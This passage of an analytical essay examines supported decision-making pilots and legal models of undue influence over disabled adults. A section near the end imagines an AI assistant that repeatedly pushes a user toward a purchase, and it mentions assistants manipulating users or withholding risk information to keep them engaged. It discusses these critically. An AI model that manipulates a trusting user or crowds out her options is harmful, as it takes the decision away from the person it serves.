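The organizers had hoped that booklets and worksheets would reduce the need for personal help, but they did not, partly because many participants could not read well. Facilitators spent an average of almost eight hours face to face with each participant, and more than 16 hours with some of those they supported directly. Even so, ten of the 26 participants never settled on a decision to work on, though some of them were making other decisions at the time.

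The time spent on support could be worthwhile. Chantelle (not her real name) tended to buy things on impulse at the pharmacy, and the state trustee paid the bill. She decided to pay it herself. Her supporter, a facilitator and the trustee's staff helped her arrange to receive the bill every two weeks, which made it easier to budget for. Once she was paying in cash, she noticed that toiletries were cheaper at the supermarket and started buying them there.

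Supporters in Sydney could be as protective as those in Massachusetts. When the evaluators first asked what supported decision-making was, one supporter spoke of decisions in the person's best interest and added, "Otherwise it would be pizzas and McDonalds." By the follow-up interview, the same supporter described the job as helping the person express what they would like to do and finding ways to make it happen. But Michael, a young man who wanted to take the bus to his day service by himself, put his plan on hold because he needed help from other people in his life, who thought it was too risky. His facilitator assumed that he valued good relationships more than independence. That may be true, but the assumption also suited the people who had opposed his plan.

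Australia's federal government designed a much larger pilot for people who had nobody suitable to help them. Some were isolated, and others had relatives who were abusive or had cognitive impairments of their own. From October 2018 to June 2023, advocates at independent disability organizations helped these people deal with the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disability services. The Department of Social Services' *Evaluation of the Decision Support Pilot* (2023), by the consulting firm Deloitte, counts 1,209 cases up to June 2022. About two-thirds of the clients were applying to join the scheme. Most of the others wanted help with planning or using the funding they already had.

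This support was narrower than what Jane or Ana received, because it concerned a single government program and came from professionals the clients had not known before. The advocates' independence was an advantage, since they had nothing to gain from a client's choice of services. But they needed time to win people's trust, sometimes more than a year. The organizations, most of which had waiting lists, did not advertise, so people without contact with local services were unlikely to hear about the pilot.

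Minnesota also had a shortage of supporters. The Minnesota Department of Human Services' *Supported Decision Making in Minnesota* (2025) describes the work of five organizations that received state grants to promote alternatives to guardianship. Some people who could have benefited from supported decision-making had no friends, relatives or professionals to act as supporters, and only some of the organizations could find supporters for them.

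### What changed for participants

The Sydney pilot is the only one of the four in which evaluators asked participants the same questions before and after. At the start, three participants said they were not confident about making decisions. At the follow-up, usually 12 to 16 weeks later, everyone who answered said they were quite or very confident. Their supporters, however, thought the participants had become slightly less confident. Westwood Spice suggests that the supporters may have become more aware of how complicated decisions are.

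Participants also rated how much control they had over their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. Of the 12 who did so more than once, five gave a higher rating in their last interview than in their first, four gave a lower one and three gave the same. The average rose from 7.0 to 7.2. One person went from 5 to 10 and another from 10 to 2. The biggest gains were among people who had started at 5 or below, but random variation in people's answers between interviews would also produce this pattern.

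The clearest improvement was in decisions about money, which most participants had wanted to make for themselves. By the end, two-thirds said they made most or all of their financial decisions, compared with one in five at the start, though six people had left by then. The change was smaller for the nine whose money the state trustee managed, so support seems to have helped least where somebody else held the legal power to decide. Of those nine, three reported making more financial decisions, three no change, and one fewer, while two gave no answer that the evaluators could compare.

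Of the four evaluations, only the national Australian one has a comparison group. Deloitte matched 597 clients with 597 other people in the scheme's records who were similar in age, type and severity of disability, language, location and other respects. Among clients who were not yet in the scheme, 53 percent had their applications accepted, compared with 65 percent in the comparison group.

Deloitte warns against taking this to mean that the pilot made things worse, because the people in the comparison group had applied on their own terms, probably with help from family, while many of the pilot's clients would otherwise never have applied. One client, whom an advocate met in a boarding house, had no previous diagnosis and eventually received 200,000 Australian dollars in funding. The objection is a good one, but it also means that nobody knows how the clients would have done without the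 pilot. Deloitte also used the comparison group to show that clients waited less time for a funding review, 30 days on average instead of 39. The group suits that purpose better, since everyone who asks for a review is already in the scheme. Still, the records did not show who needed help with decisions, so Deloitte had to infer it from a survey question about who made most of the decisions in the person's life.

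The Department of Social Services report adds that acceptance into the scheme was never the right measure, because the aim was to help clients make their own decisions. There is much less evidence on that aim, and it comes mainly from the advocates' organizations and from interviews with eight clients. The organizations described clients who had learned to ask for alternatives or turn down a suggestion. Almost all of the eight clients interviewed were satisfied, and one said that he used to be a "YES man" and could now come up with choices himself.

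Between July 2024 and September 2025, the five Minnesota organizations worked directly with 567 people. Of these, 81 were in a supported decision-making program, and 71 avoided guardianship through a less restrictive arrangement, regained some of their rights, or had a guardianship ended. Some of the 71 may not have been among the 81, so 71 out of 81 is not a success rate. Most of the 71 had set up an alternative such as a health care directive, which a person can also make without continuing support. Very few people made a written agreement with supporters. The organizations said building a network of supporters takes a long time, and some did not consider a written agreement necessary.

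The evaluators in Minnesota interviewed 16 staff members and no clients. They say that their design could not measure the program's impact and that they did not report on clients' wellbeing or satisfaction. They still recommend that the state maintain or increase the funding.

The Minnesota Department of Human Services evaluators, summarizing earlier research, report that other pilots varied widely in scope and rigor, but that most suggested supported decision-making could replace guardianship. In several pilots, courts ended some participants' guardianships. In others, including one that former New York judge Kristin Booth Glen described in 2020, participants were still trying to end theirs when the pilot finished. Some studies found that supporters became more confident, used more techniques to involve the people they supported, and got on better with them.

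### Does satisfaction show that support works?

Most participants whom evaluators interviewed were satisfied. It takes several further assumptions, some of them doubtful, to conclude from this that supported decision-making works.

These findings depend on people having said what they thought and on evaluators having heard from the right people. In the national Australian pilot, the organizations nominated clients for interview, and some withdrew their nominations after learning that the government was closing the pilot. They also said that clients typically could not understand the questions on the standard satisfaction form. In Sydney, some participants had a support person with them during the interview, and four could not answer the question about confidence because the idea was too hard to explain. People who depend on their supporters may also hesitate to criticize them, as Ruby's fear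 that her supporters might leave suggests. The results also mostly leave out people who quit, who made up 23 percent of participants in Sydney and 14 percent of clients in the national pilot.

Even if the satisfaction was sincere, something other than supported decision-making may have caused it. Participants in Massachusetts were also getting shared living, and care managers could not separate its effects from those of supported decision-making for two of the nine. One family there said the pilot had merely "put a title" on what they were already doing. In Sydney, participants got hours of attention from friendly and experienced facilitators, which many people would enjoy whether or not it helped them make decisions. A trial could deal with this by offering support to half of the volunteers right away and to the other half a year later. Trials of training, such as the two of the La Trobe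 framework that were under way in 2018, can show whether trained supporters do better than untrained ones, but not whether a person is better off with a supporter than without one.

The most serious gap in the evidence is whether the decisions were the participants' own. In all four pilots, the evaluators relied on interviews and program records and did not watch supporters help anyone decide. In Sydney, supporters generally believed they had given more help than participants felt they had received, and neither side's account would necessarily reveal that a supporter had withheld an option. To find out, an evaluator could list the options realistically open to a participant, compare them with the ones her supporter presented, and ask her in private what she had known about the rest. This would take more work than a satisfaction survey, but without it a pilot could get excellent results even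 if its supporters were tactful but controlling.

Finally, the results may not apply to people unlike the participants. The Massachusetts pilot accepted only people whose families approved. All participants in the Massachusetts and Sydney pilots could communicate in speech, although four in Sydney needed help from someone who knew them. These pilots therefore provide almost no evidence about Edward or Ellie, who rely on supporters to work out what they want from their reactions and have the least chance of correcting a supporter who gets it wrong.

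The pilots showed that, with help, some people who might have been placed under guardianship made serious decisions about surgery, medication and money, and that the people around them accepted those decisions. Good support took many hours, and a large share of the people who needed it had no friend or relative available to provide it. It remains unclear how often supporters steered the people they were helping.

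### How proponents reply

Many advocates would say that people should not have to prove that support improves their lives before they may make their own decisions. At the dinner the Massachusetts pilot held to celebrate the end of the man's guardianship, the disability rights consultant Michael Kendrick argued that it is unfair to require good decisions from people with disabilities when everyone else may make bad ones. Other people marry unwisely and get divorced without losing their right to marry.

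Kendrick is right about the legal question. Ana's right to spend her own money should not depend on a randomized trial when nobody else's in her family does. But a right to decide does not show that a particular way of helping people decide works well. Someone whose supporter shows her only the safe options keeps her legal rights but may still have little say. Proponents have as much reason as anyone to find out how often this happens.

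They also reply that guardianship has not had to meet this standard. Pell and Mulkern cite figures showing that 8 percent of adults with intellectual or developmental disabilities who received public services in Louisiana had guardians, compared with 84 percent in Missouri. Differences in people's abilities can hardly explain such a gap. In Florida, where guardians must review whether the person still needs them, a study found no case of anyone regaining their rights. In a survey of Minnesota judicial officers handling guardianship cases, only 64 percent said that before appointing a guardian they always confirmed that less restrictive options would not work. A care manager with 25 years' experience told Pell and Mulkern that people treat the word "guardian" like "pixie dust" that guarantees safety.

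The best reply to doubts about the evidence for supported decision-making is that courts often have to choose between it and guardianship, and weak evidence for support is no reason to prefer guardianship if the evidence for guardianship is no better. However, some of the figures that proponents use are weaker evidence than they seem. American adults with disabilities who have no guardian are more likely than those with one to have an ordinary job, a wide circle of friends and the freedom to date. But courts are presumably less likely to appoint guardians for people who were already managing well, so the difference does not show the effect of guardianship itself.

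A third reply is that the pilots were never meant to prove that supported decision-making works for everyone. The Massachusetts organizers chose willing families so they could learn how to set up such an arrangement before taking on harder cases. Pell and Mulkern list the people the pilot left out and call for further work with them. A small pilot is enough for some purposes. The man whose guardianship ended needed only to persuade a judge that he could manage with his family's help, and how other people fared had little bearing on that. But a state that wants to offer supporters to thousands of people, many without family to call on, needs to know how those supporters will behave when nobody is evaluating them.

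## What makes influence undue

In general terms, influence is undue when it makes a decision no longer properly the person's own. The Mental Welfare Commission for Scotland (2024) requires supported decision-making to be free of undue influence, but English judges have written about the concept for more than two centuries without settling on one test. Supporters influence the people they help even when they try not to, and care managers in the Massachusetts pilot found it hard to say whether a mother had gone too far when she objected to her son's games day.

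A finding of undue influence affects the supported person as well as the influencer. An English court can set aside a gift or contract obtained through undue influence. Craigie notes that a 2008 law in Alberta, Canada, lets anyone refuse to recognize a supported decision if they have reasonable grounds to believe the supporter exercised undue influence. Under such a law, a hotel that suspected Ana's friend of talking her into the trip could turn Ana away. The definition of undue influence needs to be broad enough to protect people from supporters who control them, but not so broad that it gives strangers an excuse to ignore a disabled person's decisions.

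### Persuasion, nudging, deception and coercion

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several overlapping kinds of influence. Rational persuasion gives someone reasons. Manipulation typically bypasses their reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias. Deception aims to make them believe something false, and coercion leaves them no acceptable alternative. A nudge changes how they perceive a situation without closing off any option. On some German motorways, for instance, painted lines get closer together before a hazard, which makes drivers feel they are speeding up, so they slow down.

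Ana's brother could persuade, nudge, deceive or coerce her into buying the coat. He persuades her if he shows her what the weather is usually like in January, and nudges her if he leaves the coat catalog open on the kitchen table. He deceives her if he falsely says the hotel has closed. He coerces her if he threatens to stop driving her to work and she has no other way to get there.

Coercion, deception, persuasion and nudging describe what the brother does, but most definitions of undue influence concern what has happened to Ana's decision, so identifying his method doesn't always show whether his influence was undue. A choice she makes under coercion is hardly ever her own, but a lie may make no difference if she had already decided to stay at home. Persuasion is normally harmless, yet it can wear down someone who is ill. Most nudges leave people free to choose, but if Ana always picks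 the first option on a list, whoever writes the list comes close to choosing for her.

Craigie distinguishes six models of undue influence, using the disability convention, guidance from advocacy organizations and public bodies, and the law of England and Wales.

### A list of forbidden methods

The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives the narrowest definition. In its General Comment, influence is undue when the interaction between supporter and supported person includes "signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation." Craigie calls this a "modes of influence" model because the definition depends on the method the influencer used.

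The Committee's list suits the Scottish case of the young woman whose new friends pressed her to get tattoos. A tattoo artist with links to the group also persuaded her, and the worry is that they manipulated her for money. Someone applying the list can object to how they treated her without working out whether she really wants the tattoos. The list also makes clear what supporters must not do.

The Committee's list fits *Re T*, an English medical case, less well. T, who was pregnant and ill, refused blood transfusions. Her mother was a Jehovah's Witness, a faith T had renounced, and T brought up transfusions "out of the blue" just after being alone with her mother. Her baby was stillborn, and T's condition worsened until she was unconscious. The Court of Appeal decided that the mother's influence had been undue. But the mother presumably urged beliefs she sincerely held, and nothing on the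 list obviously describes that. The list could also miss the shared living provider in Massachusetts who limited a woman's choices to "all good", unless leaving out an option counts as deception.

### The overborne will

In English property and contract law, whether influence is undue depends on its effect on the person. The classic statement is in *Hall v Hall*, a case about a will. The judge, Sir J. P. Wilde, held that people may fairly press a testator (the person making the will) with persuasion and appeals to affection, gratitude or pity. Pressure becomes undue if it can "overpower the volition without convincing the judgment," even without force or threats. The testator "may be led but not driven." People First in Scotland similarly defines undue influence as making a person act differently from "their free will."

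Under this test, the same words can be harmless to one person and undue influence on another. The judge in *Edwards* observed that a weak and ill person's will is easier to overbear than a healthy one's. He cited an earlier ruling that merely talking to a feeble testator might tire him into doing anything "for quietness' sake."

The test fits *Re T* better than the Committee's list does. Lord Donaldson, the lead judge, said the question was whether a patient means what he says or is "merely saying it for a quiet life," to satisfy someone else, or because persuasion has left him unable to think and decide for himself. He told hospitals to consider how strong the patient's will is, given any pain, tiredness or depression; how close the patient is to the person persuading him; and whether the arguments are of an especially forceful kind, such as religious ones. All three considerations suggested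 undue influence in T's case. Even so, the judge who first heard the case found that her mother's influence did not destroy her volition, so the test does not guarantee that courts will agree.

The overborne will test is weakest when influence has lasted for years and the person has come to agree. Craigie describes a 22-year-old man with physical and intellectual disabilities who did not want to stay at a residential rehabilitation center. His mother's influence over him was pervasive, but the Court of Protection, which hears cases about mental capacity, found that the wishes he expressed were his own. This may well have been right, since most people get many of their opinions from their parents. But the same reasoning allows a supporter to press very hard for as long as it takes, provided the person is eventually convinced.

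### Inference from the situation

English courts can infer undue influence from the circumstances, because what a husband says to his wife at home usually leaves no evidence. The leading explanation is in the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), in which the judges heard eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) still lists it among the most prominent cases, and the UK Supreme Court returned to the subject in June 2025.

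Lord Nicholls explained that the person challenging a transaction normally has to prove that she trusted the other party or that he had gained ascendancy over her. She also has to prove that the transaction calls for an explanation because ordinary motives such as friendship or charity do not readily account for it. The other party must then produce evidence that he did not abuse his position, for example by showing that she had independent advice. For some relationships, such as parent and child or doctor and patient, the law presumes the influence, so she has to prove only that the transaction calls for an explanation.

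Lord Nicholls illustrates this with *Bainbrigge v Browne*, a nineteenth-century case that fits the model well. An impoverished father got his children to pledge money due to them under a family settlement as security for his mortgage debts. The children won, despite no direct evidence that he had pressured them, because none of them was fully free of his control or seemed to know about business, and he never appeared in court to explain himself.

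The law presumes undue influence only when something needs explaining, which keeps the rule within reason. Without this requirement, Lord Nicholls remarks, the law would presume undue influence behind every Christmas present from a child to a parent. But the requirement also means the model misses people like Michael, the young man in the Sydney pilot who put off taking the bus by himself because the people he relied on thought it was too risky. His decision not to take the bus doesn't call for an explanation, however he reached it.

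### Incapacity caused by influence

After the Mental Capacity Act came into force, a court tried treating undue influence as a form of mental incapacity. In *Re A*, a married woman with a learning disability had stopped taking contraception. The judge found a "completely unequal dynamic" between her and her husband, and concluded that she lacked the capacity to decide about contraception because his coercive pressure left her unable to weigh up the pros and cons.

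This model usefully requires the court to identify which ability the pressure took away. In *Re A* this was the ability to weigh information, which is plausible for someone who cannot consider an option without thinking of her husband's reaction. The model works badly for an adult who guarantees a parent's debt under pressure, or for a woman whose partner abuses her. It seems wrong to say they lack mental capacity, because the problem is how someone else is treating them. The Act also requires an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, so this protection depends on something like a diagnosis and on the kind of capacity test that the Committee opposes.

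### Will and vulnerability

English judges can sometimes protect adults who have capacity under the Mental Capacity Act by using the High Court's inherent jurisdiction, a power to fill gaps that statutes leave. The judge combines the overborne will test with a finding that the person is vulnerable. In *Re L*, for example, an elderly couple lived with a son who reportedly threatened and controlled them. The court could act on the son's influence without finding anything wrong with the parents' minds.

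Douglas Meyers's case is much harder. He was almost 98 and blind, and lived in his own bungalow with a son whose aggression had driven carers away. In September 2018 he phoned a care line 15 times, and a social worker found him dehydrated and ill with an infection, in a house without furniture, heating or hot water. He recovered in a care home and then asked to go back to live with his son. He had promised his late wife that he would look after the son.

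In the High Court's *Southend-On-Sea Borough Council v Meyers* (2019), Mr Justice Hayden accepted that Mr Meyers had the mental capacity to decide where and with whom to live. He saw no evidence that the son had forced Mr Meyers, physically or verbally, and a social worker was certain that the son was no longer coercing him, if he ever had. But the judge thought the relationship had distorted Mr Meyers's feelings of duty, guilt and love, and he called the son's influence "malign in its effect if not in its intention." He barred Mr Meyers from living with his son, though Mr Meyers could go home, with care, if the son moved out. Lawyers on both sides argued that until then he would in practice have to stay in the care home.

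39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Case* says that findings like these would normally mean no court could intervene. The best evidence for the judge's view is that Mr Meyers told the court in October that he did not want his son to live with him, but by November he did. However, the judge never identified anything the son had said or done to cause this change. The judge also found it hard to reconcile Mr Meyers's willingness to die for the relationship with his obvious love of life, although plenty of parents who love life would take a serious risk for a child. The danger to Mr Meyers seems to have decided the case, and the judge said that preserving life "will always weigh heavily."

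Craigie doubts that the concept of vulnerability adds anything, because courts applying the overborne will test can already consider how ill or tired a person is and how close they are to the influencer. A separate finding of vulnerability increases the risk that judges will treat a disability as evidence of undue influence. The council's lawyer came close to doing this when she conceded that Mr Meyers was vulnerable because he was blind. The judge disagreed and said Mr Meyers's vulnerability came from his relationship with his son. Lucy Series, however, has suggested that this model may be appropriate for supported decision-making.

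### Discursive control

Craigie's own proposal builds on the Code of Practice for the Mental Capacity Act, under which people who help with a decision should not use "undue pressure." The Code's description of such pressure includes "seeking to influence the person's decision," which, taken literally, would rule out most support. Craigie sets clearer limits by adapting the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of discursive control, meaning a person's freedom to respond to the real features of the options and to discuss them openly. Support is undue if it limits the person's ability to respond to features the options had before the supporter became involved, or limits what the two can discuss about those features.

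A supporter can point out likely consequences and discuss what the person values in life. She must not add threats, incentives or emotional leverage, because these give the person new reasons that compete with the real ones. Aggression is also undue because it tends to end the discussion.

In the tattoo case, the price and look are features of the tattoo, but the loss of the young woman's friends is a penalty the group attached to saying no. This makes the group's influence undue, and the Commission's remedy of information and time to think would not remove the penalty. Lord Nicholls similarly says that someone can fully understand a large gift and still make it under another person's undue influence.

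The model does not deal well with the appeals that *Hall v Hall* allows. Suppose a daughter reminds her father, who is writing his will, that she nursed him for ten years. Her care is a real reason to leave her something, and it existed before the conversation. It is also emotional leverage if she brings it up whenever he mentions her sister. Craigie's test does not make clear when a true reminder becomes leverage. And if uninvited advice can close down a discussion, as Craigie suggests, many ordinary doctors and friends exert undue influence.

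On the evidence in the judgment, Mr Meyers would probably have been free to go home under this test. His son's need for him was a real part of their life together, and Mr Meyers discussed it lucidly with a psychiatrist, his social worker and the judge. The answer might be different if his son's outbursts had made him afraid to talk about it at home.

### Does the influencer have to do something wrong?

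The House of Lords judgment supports both answers. Lord Nicholls wrote that undue influence has "a connotation of impropriety" and means that someone has misused their influence. But he also said that influence is undue whenever the resulting consent should not fairly be treated as "the expression of a person's free will." Even a kind and honest person can influence someone in that way.

The legal scholars Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin argued that undue influence can occur without wrongdoing, because it depends on whether consent was impaired. Their critics reply that it is a fiction to say someone gave no effective consent when she acted knowingly and intentionally, and that it is somewhat insulting to call her decision-making impaired. The contract law scholar Mindy Chen-Wishart observes that English courts do not require bad conduct to infer undue influence, although their judgments often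 use the language of wrongdoing.

The cases of T's mother and Mr Meyers's son suggest that Birks and Chin are right that a supporter's influence can be undue without wrongdoing. If T refused blood only to satisfy her mother, the refusal was not really hers, whether her mother was pious or cruel. Wrongdoing matters instead to whether the influencer should be blamed or punished. The complaint about insult still has some force, especially for disabled people, who have often been told that their decisions are not real. Discursive control partly avoids the insult because it places the fault in the conversation between two people, so no one has to call the supported person's mind weak.

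### Does the outcome have to be bad?

Lord Nicholls confirmed that, in law, a transaction can result from undue influence without leaving the influenced person worse off, although he added that the issue is unlikely to arise when the transaction is innocuous. The position is less clear in practice, because some later cases suggest that courts will not infer undue influence without an unfair or harmful result. Chen-Wishart argues that unfairness "is of the essence" of the doctrine.

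Judges also seem to apply the test more or less strictly depending on what is at stake. In *Mrs U*, a man had agreed that his wife could use his frozen sperm if he died. The fertility clinic, which had ethical concerns, asked him to withdraw this consent, and he did. He died suddenly soon afterward, and his widow argued that the clinic had unduly influenced him. The Court of Appeal ruled against her, saying that courts should be slow to find undue influence when the law on fertility treatment depends so heavily on consent. Unlike in Mr Meyers's case, nobody's life depended on the decision.

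A bad outcome can be evidence of undue influence. If a woman gives her savings to a carer she has known for a month, it is sensible to ask how that happened. It is much less fair to make harm part of the definition, because supported people would then be free to take advice only if they chose safely. This would undermine the dignity of risk, the principle that people with disabilities may take reasonable risks as others do. Suppose Ana's friend encourages the trip and her brother presses for the coat. A court using a harm-based test would suspect the friend, since the trip uses up most of Ana's savings, but would have no reason to look at the brother, however hard he pushed.

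### Can pressure toward a prudent choice be undue?

Craigie expects that if most supporters are well-meaning, many complaints will be about this kind of pressure. Suppose Ana's brother mentions the coat at every meal for two weeks and sighs when she talks about the sea. Eventually she says "fine" and buys the coat. He has been honest, he wants her to be warm, and the coat is a good one.

Under the overborne will test, his influence was undue if Ana gave in only to stop him talking about it, and acceptable if he convinced her. Under the inference model, she would have no complaint, because a winter coat needs no explanation. Discursive control would count the sighing as emotional leverage, and would also count the repetition if it made the trip impossible to discuss.

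Nagging affects Ana differently if she depends on her brother for other things. That is a reason for the law to consider it, even though families nag each other all the time and many people will feel it is none of the law's business. If good intentions and a sensible result were a complete defense, supporters could practice substitute decision-making by wearing people down.

The objection is stronger against annulling the decision than against calling the pressure undue. If a court or a shop could cancel the purchase, Ana would lose control over it a second time. Craigie points out that influence can fall short of good support without being undue. Guidance for doctors, for example, rules out any pressure on a patient, while the law allows a considerable amount before it invalidates the patient's consent. Ryan Morgan and James Devenney, the legal scholars who noticed this gap, consider it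 a problem, but it may be useful for supported decisions. A supporter who behaves like Ana's brother is doing the job badly and should stop, and Ana should get a chance to reconsider with somebody else. The purchase should stand unless she wants to undo it.

### The three models Craigie keeps

Craigie concludes that the overborne will, inference and discursive control models could each suit supported decision-making. She does not choose among them, because adopting any of them means giving up something policy makers might care about.

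The overborne-will test covers any kind of influence and does not require wrongdoing or harm. It also fits the Convention's emphasis on a person's will and preferences, and it applies to everyone, disabled or not. However, supporters could exert a great deal of pressure before a court would intervene. Courts might also rely too readily on factors such as depression when deciding whether a supported person's will was overborne.

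The inference model suits supporters because their relationship with the person they support almost always involves trust and dependence, so nobody would need to prove either in each case. But the court must then decide which transactions need explaining, and existing law bases that decision mainly on harm or wrongdoing. Courts would therefore miss paternalistic pressure, and a supported person who wanted to do something dangerous might have to get independent advice first. Craigie says that avoiding these problems would require a different account of which transactions need explaining, but she does not supply one.

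Discursive control treats undue influence as something that happens between people, and supporters can turn it into practical rules. It also covers well-meant pressure that would not overbear anyone's will. But it might lead courts and others to set aside too many decisions, a serious failing in a law meant to give disabled people's decisions the same standing as everyone else's.

### An assistant that means no harm

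Suppose Ana has used an AI assistant every day for a year. It explains her letters, nearly always correctly, and answers at three in the morning when her friend is asleep. She asks it what to do with her $400. It recommends the coat, gives good reasons, and brings the coat up again whenever she mentions money. Its provider doesn't sell coats, and nobody there has thought about Ana's savings.

Gabriel and colleagues give several reasons why an AI assistant might have a lot of influence. People more readily believe speakers they consider trustworthy and knowledgeable, and they are likely to overestimate what an assistant knows because it can write fluently in so many styles. They may also trust it more as its answers become more personal. The assistant could even manipulate people without anyone planning it. A fitness assistant trained to keep users engaged, for example, might withhold information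 about the risks of exercising too much.

Many ordinary words for bad influence imply intent. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) lists intention, incentive and deniability as the components of manipulation, and finds it unclear whether a court would ever attribute intent to an AI system. He suggests looking at the people who built it. They may have stated their aim, as Replika's developers did when they promised users of the companion app "an actual emotional connection." They may have known that a side effect was likely, like Jeremy Bentham's hunter, who shoots at a deer knowing he will probably hit the king. Or they may have been able to foresee the harm. Krook cites a 2023 draft of the European Union's AI Act under which a provider need not have intended the harm its manipulative system caused.

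Much of the Committee's list is hard to apply when there is no intention behind the influence. If the assistant tells Ana about a cancellation fee that doesn't exist and she gives up the trip because of it, she loses as much as if her brother had lied to her. But if deception means trying to create a false belief, the assistant may not have deceived her. Signs of fear would still count, because they can be seen in Ana.

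The overborne will test gives the same result for the assistant as for the brother, because it depends only on Ana. If she buys the coat to stop the reminders, the influence was undue. Lord Donaldson's considerations also apply, since she may be tired at three in the morning and she trusts the assistant. But a persuasive assistant will usually convince her, and once she is convinced, the test allows any amount of influence. The hardest case is one where she buys the coat simply because the assistant is usually right. Its record gives her a reason to trust it, just as people have reason to trust a good doctor. The decision still seems to be hers if she would object to a recommendation that didn't suit her. If she has stopped considering the question, she fits Lord Donaldson's description of a patient who can no longer think and decide for himself.

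The inference model changes most. When a trusted person receives an unusual gift, Lord Nicholls infers that he "preferred his own interests." If Ana spent $300 on upgrades that the assistant recommended, a court could draw the same inference about the provider, which made the money. But suppose the assistant praises her generosity until she gives $300 to a charity with no connection to the provider. She trusted the assistant and the gift is surprisingly large, but nobody has taken advantage of her, so there is no abuse to infer. Krook discusses a much worse example, a Belgian man who took his own life in 2023 after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot. His widow believes he would be alive without them. As Krook notes, his death did not serve the company's interest in keeping his attention. A test based on who gained would therefore find no abuse in his case, despite the severity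 of the harm.

Under discursive control, whether influence is undue depends on its effect on the discussion, regardless of intention. The assistant's influence is undue if it tries to make Ana feel guilty about the trip, or if its reminders crowd out everything else she might ask about the coast. It is also undue if the assistant never mentions that she can afford a hotel and so prevents her from responding to a real option. But Ana may also stop discussing the trip because she takes the assistant's first answer as final, which may be the most common problem with a trusted assistant. Craigie's definition does not clearly cover this case, because the assistant would have kept talking if she had asked and so has not limited what they *can* discuss.

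Annulling decisions because of discursive control would also do more harm when assistants are involved, because they give so much unrequested advice. If a rule like Alberta's applied to them, a shop or bank could find grounds to refuse almost anything a disabled customer had discussed with an assistant. The overborne-will test is therefore better for deciding whether Ana's purchase stands, though discursive control is a better standard for how the assistant should behave. The provider should stop the reminders even if they never overbore anyone's will, but Ana's purchase of the coat is valid unless she bought it only to make them stop.

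## Safeguards on supporters, and whether an AI assistant can take the role

Courts usually find undue influence after the person has signed the contract or made the gift. Safeguards on supporters work earlier, by controlling who gets the role and what they may do in it.

Ireland has some of the most detailed rules, set out with later amendments in the Law Reform Commission's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* (2015). A "decision-making assistant" in Ireland is a human who helps a person make her own decisions, as supporters do elsewhere. A co-decision-maker makes certain decisions jointly with her. The Decision Support Service, a public body led by a Director, oversees both. Texas has a shorter law on agreements between disabled adults and their supporters. New Zealand has no such law yet, but the New Zealand Law Commission's *Review of Adult Decision-Making Capacity Law* (2026)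 recommends one and explains the drawbacks of each safeguard, which statutes rarely do.

### Choosing and dismissing supporters

Under the Irish Act, an adult who believes her capacity is in question, or soon may be, can appoint another adult as her supporter. Either of them can end the agreement at any time. This protects her from having someone in charge whom she did not want and cannot remove, which is a common complaint about guardianship. However, she may choose someone who exploits her.

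The right to dismiss a supporter also protects people less if they depend on that supporter or, like some participants in the Massachusetts pilot, cannot name anyone to tell.

Someone may also pressure her into appointing a supporter. Ireland's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) (Amendment) Act 2022* made it a crime to use fraud, coercion or undue influence to force a person to make, change or end such an agreement. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a €50,000 fine. A care facility can commit this crime if it makes a resident's place depend on signing, or leads her to believe that it does.

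### Several supporters

A person with one supporter may hear only one account of her options. If Ana's cautious friend never mentions hotels, for example, a second supporter might. Irish law lets a person appoint several supporters and choose whether they must act together or may act separately. The New Zealand Law Commission would also allow several supporters for the same decision, because Māori and some other communities have a strong collective ethos and because supporters have different strengths.

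Supporters who must act together can hold up a decision by disagreeing, and each one is another person who knows about the supported person's health or money. Two supporters from the same family may also leave out the same options. Requiring supporters to act together does nothing for someone who cannot find even one.

### Conflicts of interest

The Irish Act bars anyone convicted of an offense against a person, her property or her child from acting as her supporter. People who are bankrupt or have been convicted of fraud cannot support her in decisions about money, though they may support her in decisions about her personal welfare. The Act also bars the owner of the care facility where she lives, and the owner's employees and agents, unless they are her partner or close family.

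This last rule guards against a conflict of interest, since a care home gains if its residents decide to stay. But it can also leave a person without a supporter, because paid staff often take the role, as they did in Sydney. An Irish woman in a group home cannot appoint her support worker, even if she trusts him more than anyone else, but she can appoint a brother who expects to inherit her savings.

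The New Zealand Law Commission rejects a strict ban on conflicts of interest because relatives often have an interest in the decision but are also best placed to help. Supporters would instead have to disclose every conflict and get the person's consent. In most positions of trust, consent is valid if the person received enough information to decide, even if they didn't understand it. Under the Commission's proposal, the supporter must reasonably believe that the person understood the conflict when consenting and still understands it. If Ana's friend worked at the hotel, the friend would have to tell her, but Ana could still ask for her help.

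Texas also relies on loyalty through its standard agreement form, which requires a supporter to "act loyally and without self-interest" (Counsel Stack, *Form of Supported Decision-Making Agreement*). If the best person to provide paid services is already the supporter, the adult may name somebody else to help plan those services (Public.Law, *Tex. Est. Code Section 1357.0525*). The adult can then keep the trusted supporter for everything else, but needs a second person.

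### A written scope

A written agreement states which decisions a supporter may help with. Without one, a friend who helps with bank letters can gradually start vetting the person's boyfriends too, and the bank cannot tell whether the friend should see the letters. The New Zealand Law Commission also proposes that the agreement list any payment and any limits on the supporter's use of private information. Changes would need the same signatures and witnesses as the original, so that nobody could casually talk the person into expanding the supporter's role.

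Supporters may not hold some powers, whatever the agreement says. Under the Irish Act, a supporter may not decide for the person, and the law treats a decision she makes with help as her own. An Irish co-decision-making agreement cannot cover gifts of her property. The New Zealand Law Commission would go further and bar supporters from communicating a decision or carrying it out on her behalf, although they could help her do either. The Commission reasons that abuse is much easier for someone who can act in her name. It accepts that this is a loss for people who do not use words. They could separately appoint the supporter as their agent, but a person like Ellie might be unable to.

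Forms and witnesses may also put people off. Alzheimers New Zealand told the Commission that formal legal arrangements can be expensive. In Ireland, the Decision Support Service had registered 7,823 arrangements by the end of January 2026, according to Hayes Solicitors' *Assisted Decision Making (Capacity) Act 2015*. Most were powers of attorney, while only 202 were agreements with a supporter and 185 were co-decision-making agreements. Courts had appointed representatives in 2,014 cases. The Law Society of Ireland's *No cause for celebration in the performance of the Decision Support Service* reports that the service had forecast about 5,556 arrangements in its first six months but had reached only about 3,000 after nearly two years.

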